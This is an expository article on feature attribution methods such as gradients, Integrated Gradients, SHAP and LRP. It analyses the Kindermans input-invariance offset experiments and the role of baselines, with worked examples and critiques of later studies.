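# Input-invariance failures and impossibility theorems for feature attribution

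## What feature attribution methods compute and what they are asked to show

Feature attribution is a family of techniques that explain individual predictions of a machine-learning model. A model takes in a list of features, such as an applicant's income, debts and length of credit history, and returns a number, such as the probability that the applicant will default. A feature attribution scores each feature for its part in producing that applicant's number. For an image, the features are usually the pixels, and software draws their scores over the picture as a heatmap called a saliency map.

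Demand for such scores arose because the most accurate models are often too complicated for even experts to interpret (Lundberg and Lee, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, 2017). Developers use attributions to find faults in their models. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network for screening drug molecules in which several atoms received identical scores despite having different neighbours. This revealed a fault in the architecture, which could not distinguish atoms of the same type with the same numbers of bonds. Attributions are also used in medicine, including for cancer diagnosis, intensive-care alarms and the design of clinical trials.

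Two lines of research have found limits to what the scores can show, and both results depend on exactly what the methods compute. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, found that some methods change their scores when every input is shifted by the same fixed amount, even though the model cancels out the shift. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that two of the most popular methods can in general do no better than guessing when used to predict how a model would respond to a changed input.

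### Scores from slopes

We write the model as a function $f$ that maps $d$ features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ to one number $f(x)$. If the model sorts inputs into several classes, $f$ is its score for one of them. An attribution for the input $x$ is a list $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_d$ with one number per feature.

The simplest choice is the gradient, the slope of the output in each feature:

$$\phi_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

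The gradient measures how much a tiny change in feature $j$ would change the output, so it can miss the effect of a larger change. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a one-feature model, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives the model's only feature a score of zero, even though the output is 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$.

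Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

$$\phi_j = x_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

Linear models motivate multiplying the gradient by the input. If $f(x) = w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_d x_d$, the product for feature $j$ is $w_j x_j$, which is naturally called that feature's contribution. For other models, *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. This treats zero as a special value, which may not be justified. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that if black pixels have the value 0, the resulting saliency map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

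### Scores measured against a baseline

Gradient times input implicitly compares the feature with zero. Integrated Gradients (IG) and SHAP make the comparison explicit by requiring a baseline, which is an input or a distribution of inputs to compare the prediction against. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that a baseline is needed because people assign blame by imagining the cause absent, and a model needs some input to represent absence. They recommend a black image for object recognition and a vector of zeros for text, though they concede that the zero vector does not correspond to any valid text. Other common choices are the average of the data and a blurred copy of the image, and SHAP usually uses the training data as a whole. The methods themselves do not determine which baseline to use.

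IG, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, moves in a straight line from the baseline $b$ to the input $x$, averages the slope along the way, and multiplies by the distance covered:

$$\phi_j = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha (x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, and IG's inventors found that 20 to 300 points were enough in most of their applications. In the flat example above, with a baseline of 0, the function has slope 1 on half the line from 0 to 2 and slope 0 on the other half. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which is the whole change in the output. If the baseline is a distribution $\mu$, IG averages the formula over baselines $X$ drawn from $\mu$.

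SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee, uses no slopes at all. It applies the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who produced it together. Start with every feature at its baseline value and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, recording how much the output changes at each switch. The change that feature $j$ makes depends on which features have already switched, so SHAP averages over all orders. Written in terms of the set $S$ of features that switched before $j$, the score is

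$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \Big[ f\big(x_{S \cup \{j\}}, X_{\text{rest}}\big) - f\big(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}\big) \Big].$$

$f(x_S, X_{\text{rest}})$ is the output when the features in $S$ have their actual values and the others take theirs from a baseline draw $X$. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $j$. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so unless the model has few features, the software estimates the sum by sampling feature combinations or by a weighted regression. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) surveys these techniques.

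This is the marginal version of SHAP. Lundberg and Lee originally defined the method with conditional expectations, which average over the values the missing features tend to take given the known ones, rather than over arbitrary baseline draws. The two versions agree when the features are independent and generally differ otherwise. The marginal version evaluates the model on combinations that may never occur in the data, such as one person's income with another person's tax bill. The conditional version can give a large score to a feature the model does not use because it is correlated with one the model does use. Lundberg and Lee used the marginal version in their experiments because it is easier to compute, and most software implements that version, which is also the one Bilodeau and colleagues analyse.

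### One small model, four answers

The function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$ outputs 6 at the input $(2, 3)$ and 0 at the baseline $(0, 0)$. The two features interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the value of the other.

The slope in $x_1$ is $x_2 = 3$ and the slope in $x_2$ is $x_1 = 2$, so the gradient is $(3, 2)$. Multiplying each slope by its input gives $2 \times 3 = 6$ for $x_1$ and $3 \times 2 = 6$ for $x_2$.

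For IG, the line from the baseline to the input consists of the points $(2\alpha, 3\alpha)$. The slope in $x_1$ at each point is $3\alpha$, which averages to $3/2$ over the line. Multiplying this by the distance in $x_1$, which is 2, gives a score of 3. For $x_2$, the average slope is 1 and the distance is 3, so the score is also 3.

SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orders in which the features can be switched from 0 to their input values. Switching $x_1$ first leaves the output unchanged, since $f(0,0) = f(2,0) = 0$, while switching it second raises the output from $f(0,3) = 0$ to $f(2,3) = 6$. The average is 3, and the same reasoning gives 3 for $x_2$.

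| Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| SHAP (marginal) | 3 | 3 | 6 |

All of these scores are calculated correctly. The gradient gives the change in output when one feature rises by one, which is 3 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$. Gradient times input gives the drop in output when either feature is set to zero, which is 6 in both cases. The IG and SHAP scores match neither experiment. They split the 6 that the two features produced jointly into equal halves, so they do not show that the output responds more strongly to $x_1$ than to $x_2$.

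IG and SHAP agree in this example, but they can differ in others. Sundararajan and colleagues compare IG with the Shapley rule on $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at $(1, 3)$, with baseline $(0, 0)$. IG gives the scores $(1, 0)$, because $x_1$ is the smaller of the two all along the line from the baseline to the input, while the Shapley rule gives $(1/2, 1/2)$. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

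Changing the baseline matters at least as much. With baseline $(1, 1)$ instead of $(0, 0)$, both IG and SHAP give the product model the scores $(2, 3)$, so $x_2$ now appears more important, even though the model and the input are the same. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline along with the scores.

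The experiments often use three other methods. SmoothGrad, from Smilkov and colleagues, averages gradients over many copies of the input with random noise added, which makes saliency maps less speckled. The same averaging can be applied to other methods. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), samples inputs near the original, fits a simple model (typically a linear one) to the outputs there, and reports its coefficients. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works backwards from a neural network's output, dividing each neuron's share among the neurons that feed into it in proportion to their contributions. Shrikumar and colleagues showed that, for piecewise linear networks, a basic form of LRP reduces to gradient times input if the calculation includes the bias terms.

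### The properties that were meant to settle the choice

Attribution methods are hard to check because nobody has an independent record of how much each pixel contributed to the output. Sundararajan and colleagues considered scrambling the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the output drops. They rejected this test because a scrambled image is unlike anything the network saw in training, and the output may drop for that reason alone. If a method does poorly on the test, we can't tell whether the altered data, the model or the method is responsible. So they listed properties that any good method should have and looked for methods that have them.

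*Completeness* requires the scores to add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output on the baseline:

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

In the table, IG and SHAP satisfy this and the other two do not. The attraction is that the scores become an account of something. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that completeness allows one to read each score as a contribution to a portion of the change in output, and for *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) it is what gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. Sundararajan and colleagues thought it clearly desirable wherever people use the output as a number, as when a model sets insurance premiums from credit data. SHAP has the property for any model. IG needs the model to be reasonably smooth along the line,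 and the original paper stated that condition too loosely, as Bilodeau and colleagues note, citing Lerma and Lucas. (The function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ shows what can go wrong: on the line from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ it has a crease at every point, so there are no slopes to average.)

*Linearity* has two meanings in this literature. In Sundararajan and colleagues' paper, it means that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of theirs. This is useful for ensembles, where one wants the explanation of the combined model to follow from the explanations of its members. Bilodeau and colleagues use a narrower definition, which requires that if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_d(x_d)$, the score of feature $j$ must be the one it would receive if $f_j$ were the entire model. The narrow property does not constrain scores for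 models with interactions. The broad property implies the narrow one under the very mild additional requirement that a feature on which the output never depends gets a score of zero, since the other functions in the sum then contribute nothing to the score of feature $j$.

Weak as it looks, the narrow property does a lot in combination with completeness. A one-feature model has only one score, and completeness dictates what it is. So for every model that is a sum of one-feature functions,

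$$\phi_j = f_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f_j(X_j),$$

whatever the method. IG and SHAP cannot differ on such models, and neither can any method that someone might invent later with the same two properties. The score depends on the value of $f_j$ at the input and on its average over the baseline, and on nothing else about the function, in particular not on whether it is rising or falling at $x_j$. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem builds on this fact.

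*Implementation invariance* requires that two models which return the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they are built. A large network usually has many settings of its internal weights that compute the same function, and training may end at any of them depending on its random start. Sundararajan and colleagues considered it undesirable for an explanation to vary with an accident of that kind. All four methods in the table pass, because they use only the function's values or slopes. LRP, in the version that Sundararajan and colleagues tested, does not. With $r(z) = \max(0, z)$, their two networks compute

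$$r\big(r(x_1) - 1 - r(x_2)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad r\big(r(x_1 - 1) - r(x_2)\big).$$

The two networks give the same output for every input. When $x_1 \ge 1$, their inner expressions are equal, and when $x_1 < 1$, neither inner expression is positive, so both outputs are zero. Yet LRP gave different attribution scores for the two networks at the input $(3, 1)$.

Much of the authority of IG and SHAP comes from arguments that each is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. These properties concern how a method divides credit among features, so the arguments don't establish whether users can learn what they wanted to know from the scores.

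### What should leave the scores alone, and what they are taken to imply

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function receive the same attributions. Kindermans and colleagues proposed a further requirement, input invariance, which is that an attribution respond to a transformation of the input only as much as the model does. Suppose somebody stores the same images with a different numerical code for black and adjusts the network so that its prediction for every picture is unchanged. Implementation invariance does not apply, because the original and adjusted networks expect different numbers and are therefore different functions. But the pictures and predictions are the same, so it is hard to see why the explanations should differ.

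The other question is what a user may infer from an attribution about a changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues use the term counterfactual model behaviour for the outputs the model would give if one or more features of the input were different. A rejected applicant is asking about this behaviour when she wonders whether to pay down debt or raise her income. A change she could make to get a better decision is called recourse. A hospital is also asking about it when it wants to know whether its X-ray model relies on a spurious feature such as a watermark. These questions concern only the model, not what would happen in the world, where a person who raises her income may also change her savings and debts. Sarpong and Commey warn that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misinterpretation.

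Users commonly infer that a positive score means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a zero score means the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of the second inference from a 2021 *Nature* study by Liu and colleagues, who used Shapley values to judge which eligibility criteria for cancer trials could be removed. Liu and colleagues took a score near zero as a sign that the criterion "had no effect on the hazard ratio", a measure of patient survival.

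IG and SHAP give a score of zero to any feature the output never depends on, but a zero score doesn't prove that the model ignores the feature. For example, IG with a black baseline gives zero to every black pixel, however much the model relies on that pixel being black, because the factor $x_j - b_j$ is zero.

Even in a linear model, a feature can have a positive score when raising it lowers the output. Let $f(x) = -2x$, with input 1 and baseline 3. The score is $-2 \times (1 - 3) = 4$, but the output falls as $x$ rises. Dividing the score by the difference between the input and the baseline recovers the slope of $-2$. This correction fails for a curved function such as $f(x) = 4x - x^2$ with baseline 0. At $x = 3$ the output is 3, so any complete method gives a score of 3, and dividing by the difference gives $+1$. But the function peaks at $x = 2$, and raising $x$ from 3 to 4 lowers the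 output to 0. At $x = 4$ the score is also 0, although the slope there is $-4$. The model $f(x) = x$ with baseline 0 also gets a score of 3 at $x = 3$, but its output rises with $x$, so a user can't tell the two models apart from the score alone.

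## How a constant offset changes the attribution but not the prediction

To test for input invariance, Kindermans and colleagues built pairs of networks that make the same prediction for every picture, although the two networks receive its pixels as different numbers. They then checked whether attribution methods also give the same explanations for both networks.

### Cancelling the shift in the first layer

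Let $f_1$ be a trained network, and add one fixed vector $m$ to every input in the data, so that $x$ becomes $x + m$. Each neuron in the first layer of $f_1$ computes a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, its bias:

$$z = w \cdot x + b.$$

The second network, $f_2$, has the same weights as $f_1$ in every layer. Only the first-layer biases differ, with each $b$ becoming $b - w \cdot m$. Given the shifted input, the neuron computes

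$$w \cdot (x + m) + (b - w \cdot m) = w \cdot x + b = z.$$

The shift has cancelled. The later layers of $f_2$ are copies of those in $f_1$ and receive the same numbers, so the outputs agree as well: $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$. Since this also holds at all the points near $x$, the slopes agree too:

$$\frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_j}(x + m) = \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_j}(x).$$

$f_2$ is not trained separately, which rules out a real difference between the models as the reason their explanations differ. Two separate training runs would usually produce somewhat different functions.

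The networks are related by $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$, so they generally return different outputs for the same raw input. Implementation invariance therefore does not apply to the pair, so IG can still fail the shift test even though it has this property.

Kindermans and colleagues justify input invariance by arguing that an explanation is unreliable if it responds to factors that don't contribute to the prediction. The offset seems a clear example, since it leaves every neuron's value unchanged.

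### The offset in a picture with two pixels

The model $f_1(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2$ takes two pixels as input, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1. For the picture $(0, 1)$, a black pixel followed by a white one, the output is 1. The gradient is $(2, 1)$, so gradient times input gives the scores $(0, 1)$, which assign all the credit to the white pixel.

If we now store black as −1 and white as 0, then $m = (-1, -1)$ and the same picture becomes $(-1, 0)$. Since $w \cdot m = -3$, the bias rises from 0 to 3, and the new model is $f_2(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 + x_2 + 3$. Its output is $-2 + 0 + 3 = 1$, as before, and its gradient is still $(2, 1)$. But gradient times input now gives $(-2, 0)$, so the white pixel's score has fallen from 1 to 0 and the black pixel's from 0 to −2.

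The same thing happens in any network. If $g_j$ is the slope in feature $j$, the new score is

$$(x_j + m_j)\, g_j = x_j g_j + m_j g_j,$$

so the offset adds $m_j g_j$ to the old score. With $m_j = -1$, the score of a white pixel goes from $g_j$ to 0, and the score of a black pixel goes from 0 to $-g_j$. The heatmap moves from the white parts of the picture to the black parts and the signs flip.

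Both lists of scores are arithmetically correct. For a linear model, gradient times input gives the drop in output when a pixel's stored number goes to zero, and zero means black in the first encoding and white in the second. Turning the black pixel white raises the output by 2, so its score in the second encoding is −2. The encoding therefore determines whether each pixel is compared with black or with white, and a user who sees only the heatmap can't tell which.

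Both lists satisfy completeness, so it does not help to choose between them. IG with a baseline of zero gives the same scores as gradient times input in this example, because the model is linear. In the first encoding, the output is 1 at the input and 0 at the baseline, and the scores add up to the difference, 1. In the second, the output is 1 at the input and 3 at the baseline, and the scores add up to −2.

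### The test on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. Their first network had three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on images with pixel values from 0 to 1. The second network had the corrected biases and took images with values from −1 to 0. Both networks classified 98.3% of digits correctly. This is below the best results on MNIST, but Kindermans and colleagues say the gap does not significantly affect their findings, and the algebra above holds at any accuracy.

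They then drew heatmaps for the same digits from both networks. The plain gradient gave identical heatmaps, as it must. So did Guided Backprop and PatternNet, which the paper calls signal methods because they try to isolate the input patterns that activate neurons in higher layers. Guided Backprop works backwards through the network like the gradient but discards negative values at each ReLU. PatternNet also works backwards, but uses patterns estimated from the data in place of the weights. None of the three methods multiplies by the input, so the offset doesn't directly affect the scores.

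The paper also claims that these methods would fail the requirement if the two networks had different weights, even if their predictions agreed for every input. That may well be true of Guided Backprop and PatternNet, but it can't be true of the gradient, because two functions that agree everywhere also have the same slopes everywhere.

Gradient times input changed because of the $m_j g_j$ term. Kindermans and colleagues tried IG with two baselines. With a baseline of zeros, which is a black image in the first encoding and a white image in the second, the heatmaps differed between the encodings. With a baseline filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset, which is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second and therefore black in both, the heatmaps were identical. This second baseline shifts together with the input, so $x_j - b_j$ stays the same, and the model has the same gradient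 at matching points on the old and new lines between baseline and input. Every quantity in the IG formula is therefore unchanged. In the two-pixel example, the black baseline gives $(0, 1)$ in both encodings.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) also changed. Kindermans and colleagues treat it as a case of Deep Taylor Decomposition, a method that passes the output back through the network layer by layer and measures each neuron's inputs against a reference point. LRP is the case in which the reference point is zero. A neuron with score $s$ then passes to its inputs the scores

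$$\frac{w_j x_j}{w \cdot x}\, s.$$

Applied to the two-pixel models, with $s$ equal to the output of 1, this rule gives $(0, 1)$ in the first encoding and $(1, 0)$ in the second. The credit moves entirely from the white pixel to the black one, and both lists add up to the prediction. (The rule leaves the bias out of the denominator. If we include it, the second list becomes $(-2, 0)$, as for gradient times input.)

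PatternAttribution is the same decomposition with a different reference point, which it takes from the way the data vary. It replaces $x_j / (w \cdot x)$ in the rule with a weight $a_j$, and for a linear model

$$a = \frac{\operatorname{cov}[x, y]}{w \cdot \operatorname{cov}[x, y]},$$

where $y$ is the neuron's output. Adding a constant to a variable does not change its covariance with anything, so $a$ is the same in both encodings. If the two pixels in the example vary independently and equally, $a = (0.4, 0.2)$ and the scores are $(0.8, 0.2)$ either way.

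Kindermans and colleagues say that this makes the method input invariant by construction, and their heatmaps for it show no change. For neurons followed by a ReLU, however, they print a different formula, in which the covariance gives way to

$$E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y],$$

where $E_+$ averages only over the cases with positive $y$. If we replace $x$ with $x + m$, a term $m\,(E_+[y] - E[y])$ is left over. It vanishes only if $y$ has the same average over the positive cases as over all cases, which is not generally so. Strictly, then, the covariance argument covers linear neurons, and for ReLU neurons it needs either a different formula or patterns carried over from the original data. The paper does not discuss the difference.

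SmoothGrad passed or failed along with the method it averaged. Adding noise $\varepsilon$ to the shifted input gives $x + m + \varepsilon$, which is the shifted version of $x + \varepsilon$. If the underlying method gives these two inputs the same scores, their averages under the same noise also agree. If the underlying method is gradient times input, each noisy copy contributes an extra $m_j g_j$, and these terms average to $m_j$ times the average slope, so averaging does not remove the offset's effect. In the heatmaps, SmoothGrad's results stayed fixed when it averaged the gradient, the signal methods, PatternAttribution or IG with a black baseline, and changed when it averaged gradient times input, LRP or IG with a zero baseline.

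### A checkerboard that defeats the black baseline

IG with a black baseline passed because the offset was the same for every pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next used a checkerboard offset, which varies across the image. The corrected biases cancel $m$ whatever its shape, so the predictions again stayed the same. But the checkerboard appeared in the heatmaps for gradient times input, LRP, and IG with either baseline. Only PatternAttribution's heatmap did not change.

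The two-pixel model shows why the black baseline fails. Let $m = (1, 0)$, so only the first pixel shifts. The picture $(0, 1)$ becomes $(1, 1)$, the bias becomes −2, and the output is $2 + 1 - 2 = 1$. The first pixel now ranges from 1 to 2 across the data and the second from 0 to 1. The smallest value in the data is 0, so the rule for making a black image gives the baseline $(0, 0)$, and the IG scores are $(2, 1)$ instead of $(0, 1)$. But black for the first pixel is now 1, so the baseline $(0, 0)$ corresponds to the original input $(-1, 0)$, which is darker than black and matches no real picture.

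| Method | Uniform offset of −1 | Checkerboard offset |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | same | same, by the algebra |
| Guided Backprop, PatternNet | same | no heatmaps shown |
| Gradient times input | changed | changed |
| IG, zero baseline | changed | changed |
| IG, black baseline | same | changed |
| LRP | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | same | same |

### Drawing a cat in the explanation

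The same mechanism lets someone choose in advance what the heatmap will show. Suppose we want gradient times input to give a particular image $\hat{x}$ the scores $\hat{s}$. The shift does not affect the gradient, so we can calculate $g$ from the original network and solve $(\hat{x}_j + m_j)\, g_j = \hat{s}_j$ for the offset:

$$m_j = \frac{\hat{s}_j}{g_j} - \hat{x}_j.$$

In the two-pixel example, the target scores $(5, 0)$ require $m = (2.5, -1)$. The picture becomes $(2.5, 0)$, the bias becomes −4, the output is still 1, and the scores match the target. The formula has no solution for a pixel whose slope is zero, because that pixel scores zero whatever its value.

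Kindermans and colleagues used a hand-drawn cat as the target. They limited each entry of $m$ to the range from −0.3 to 0.3, because otherwise the heatmap would have shown only the cat and not the digit. With this limit, the scores move only part of the way to the target. In the two-pixel example, the same limit changes the picture to $(0.3, 0.7)$ and its scores to $(0.6, 0.7)$, which lie between the original scores $(0, 1)$ and the requested $(5, 0)$.

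The cat was visible in the heatmaps for gradient times input, LRP, and IG with both baselines, even though the formula targets only gradient times input. PatternAttribution again showed no change. The predictions did not change either, so someone who only compared the altered system's outputs with the original's would find nothing wrong.

To do this, a manipulator would need control of both the preprocessing and the first-layer biases. The formula also uses the gradient at one chosen image, while the offset applies to the whole dataset. For another image $x$, the added score is $m_j$ times the slope at $x$. Slopes differ between images, so the result may not resemble a cat. The offset is also part of the input, and a change of 0.3 is almost a third of the range from black to white, so a person who looked at the stored images could notice the pattern there too.

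Kindermans and colleagues acknowledge that a person inspecting the attribution would notice the cat. They are more concerned about audio and language models, where nobody can judge an explanation at a glance, and about accidental distortions that don't form a recognizable image. They suggest normalizing the data before computing attributions. For example, subtracting the average image removes any constant offset, because the offset shifts the average by $m$ too. They warn that normalization won't protect against every transformation, and they tested only constant offsets.

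### How strong the evidence is

Kindermans and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017 and published it in 2019 as a chapter of the book *Explainable AI*. The evidence in the 2017 paper consists of heatmaps that readers compare by eye. The offset experiments all use one small network and one dataset. The paper also uses a larger network, VGG16, on ordinary photographs, but only to show that the heatmaps from IG and Deep Taylor Decomposition change with the reference point.

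For most of the methods, a few lines of algebra prove whether the scores change or stay fixed, so the pictures aren't needed for that. The algebra can't show how much the change matters in practice. Its size, $m_j g_j$, depends on the slopes, and the paper doesn't report how far the ranking of pixels moves on average over many images or in other networks.

The paper says it evaluates a convolutional neural network, but the network it describes is a multi-layer perceptron, in which every first-layer neuron has its own weight for every pixel. This matters because the construction only partly carries over to convolutional networks. A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights, with the same bias, at every position in the image. A uniform offset changes the weighted sum by the same amount at each position, so one corrected bias cancels it, except near the edges if the layer pads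 the image with zeros. A checkerboard or cat offset generally changes the sum by different amounts at different positions, which a single shared bias can't cancel. To reproduce those experiments exactly in a convolutional network, the first layer would need a separate bias for each position.

Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes an automated version of the test. It adds a constant to the inputs (−1 by default), corrects the model's bias so that the outputs agree, and checks whether the attributions stay the same. It accepts only a single constant for the whole input, which excludes the checkerboard and cat offsets. Because the check is pass-or-fail, it also treats a slight change in the scores the same as a complete reversal.

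In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) replaced the original test's visual comparison with the rank correlation between attributions before and after a constant offset, where 1 means that the features keep the same order. They tested a small perceptron on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using 1,000 sampled images. The plain gradient scored only 0.50 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10.

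These figures can't come from the same test that the gradient was said to pass. If the biases cancel the offset exactly, the two gradients are identical and the correlation is 1. Zhou and colleagues don't mention correcting the biases. They say only that they applied offsets to the data "with the same model architecture", which could also describe training a second network on the shifted images. They attribute the low figure on CIFAR-10 to the network's low accuracy, about 59%. Accuracy could matter if they compared two separately trained networks, but it makes no difference under exact cancellation. SmoothGrad's score on MNIST, 0.59, also suggests a different test, because it is higher than the plain gradient's, which would be impossible in the original test. The numbers probably measure how stable gradients are under some larger change to the system, and they neither confirm nor contradict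 the earlier result.

Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, provide related evidence from tabular data instead of images. They generated data in which the outcome was a sum of separate effects of 12 features, so they knew each feature's true effect for every case. They trained networks on the data after different kinds of scaling and measured how closely each feature's attributions followed its true effects across 1,000 test cases, repeating each simulation 200 times. Methods with a baseline of zero did worse, and less consistently, when the scaling did not centre the features at zero, and they did worse as the effects became more complex. Using each feature's average as the baseline fixed this.

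Koenen and Wright trained a new network for each kind of scaling, so their comparison does not isolate the offset as the bias correction does. They report that the networks performed very similarly on the continuous features, which makes it less likely that differences in the models explain the result. Their correlation measure also cannot detect every change an offset causes. In a linear model, an offset adds the same amount, $m_j w_j$, to feature $j$'s score in every case, and adding a constant does not change a correlation across cases. Gradient times input can therefore get a perfect correlation for each feature even though the offset has changed which feature ranks highest for a given person. This may be why the zero-baseline methods did almost as well as the others on linear effects. When the effects are curved, the slope differs between cases, so the added amount also differs and the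 correlation falls.

Some later accounts state the original finding more broadly than the experiment supports. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) lists IG as not input invariant without mentioning the baseline. In the MNIST test, IG failed with a baseline of zero but passed with a black image as the baseline, as long as the offset was uniform. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) repeated the comparison and also recovered the original explanation from the zero baseline by shifting that baseline by the same amount as the data.

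## Whether the choice of baseline removes the offset problem

The main objection to the offset result is that the baseline determines what an attribution explains. IG and SHAP compare one prediction with another, so comparing a digit with a black picture explains something different from comparing it with a white one. When the encoding changes, the numbers that represent a black picture change too, so the baseline has to change with them. On this view, Kindermans and colleagues got different attributions from IG because they kept the baseline's numbers the same, which meant comparing the digit with a different picture after the encoding changed.

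### Moving the baseline with the data

Recall that the altered network is $f_2(x) = f_1(x - m)$. If we shift both the input and the baseline by $m$, the IG score of feature $j$ is

$$\big((x_j + m_j) - (b_j + m_j)\big) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_2}{\partial x_j}\big(b + m + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha = (x_j - b_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_1}{\partial x_j}\big(b + \alpha(x - b)\big)\, d\alpha.$$

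The slopes match, as before, and the right-hand side is the original score. The argument doesn't require $m$ to be uniform, so it also covers the checkerboard and cat offsets. In the two-pixel example with $m = (1, 0)$, the black baseline becomes $(1, 0)$ and the scores are $(0, 1)$ again.

For SHAP, the background data have to shift. If the input $x$ and a background draw $X$ have both moved by $m$, so has every mixture of them, and

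$$f_2(x_S + m_S,\; X_{\text{rest}} + m_{\text{rest}}) = f_1(x_S, X_{\text{rest}}).$$

In a linear model, feature $j$'s SHAP score is $w_j(x_j - \mu_j)$, where $\mu_j$ is the feature's average in the background data, as *Beyond Demographic Parity* (2023) notes. If an offset $m_j$ is added to the feature in both the input and the background data, it cancels from the difference and the score stays the same. SHAP users often avoid the offset problem without trying to, because they take the background from training data in the same encoding as the input.

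The IG identity also explains the failures. Setting $b = -m$ shows that IG with a zero baseline on the altered network gives the same scores as IG with baseline $-m$ on the original one, so the offset has the same effect as changing the baseline from zero to $-m$. The new baseline is a white picture for the uniform offset of −1 and the negative of the cat offset for the cat.

### Affine scale invariance

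The principle that input and baseline should move together is older than the offset experiment. It comes from the theory of cost sharing, the part of game theory that IG and SHAP draw on, and its name there is affine scale invariance. Let $T$ replace one feature $x_i$ with $c x_i + d$, where $c \neq 0$. A method $A$ has the property if

$$A(x, b, f) = A\big(T(x), T(b), f \circ T^{-1}\big).$$

The model $f \circ T^{-1}$ converts the feature back to its old units before applying $f$. If $T$ converts Fahrenheit to Celsius, the temperature feature must get the same score on either scale. A constant shift applies $T$ to each feature in turn, with $c = 1$ and $d = m_j$. In that case, $f \circ T^{-1}$ is the network with the corrected biases.

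Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, gave a short proof for a family that includes the cost-sharing versions of both IG and single-baseline SHAP. Stretching a feature by $c$ multiplies its distance from the baseline by $c$ and divides the slope by $c$, so the product stays the same. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, justify the axiom on the grounds that a feature's zero point and units should not determine its attribution. (Their printed formula has the two models the wrong way round. The version above follows *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, by Lundstrom and Razaviyayn.)

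The axiom also helps to single out IG. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider methods that add up slopes along one path from baseline to input, with no feature reversing direction. They prove that IG is the only such method that satisfies affine scale invariance and gives equal scores to interchangeable features with equal values. The axiom contributes mainly by fixing the path's shape. If every feature differs from its baseline value, rescaling can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones, so a method whose scores don't depend on units must always use a stretched copy of the same path.

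Sundararajan and Najmi use the axiom similarly. Their proof shifts each feature so that its baseline value is zero, then applies theorems about cost sharing, where the baseline is always zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report objections to carrying uniqueness theorems over from cost sharing in this way, but the shifting step is sound. The zero baseline causes no problem in the proof because the input, model and baseline all shift together, whereas the offset experiment shifts the input and model but leaves the baseline at zero.

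### Rules for finding the baseline again

The objection assumes that someone knows which baseline is the right one to move, but the methods don't specify one. In practice, people often choose the baseline by convention, usually based on the stored numbers (all zeros, for example) rather than on what those numbers represent about a picture or a patient.

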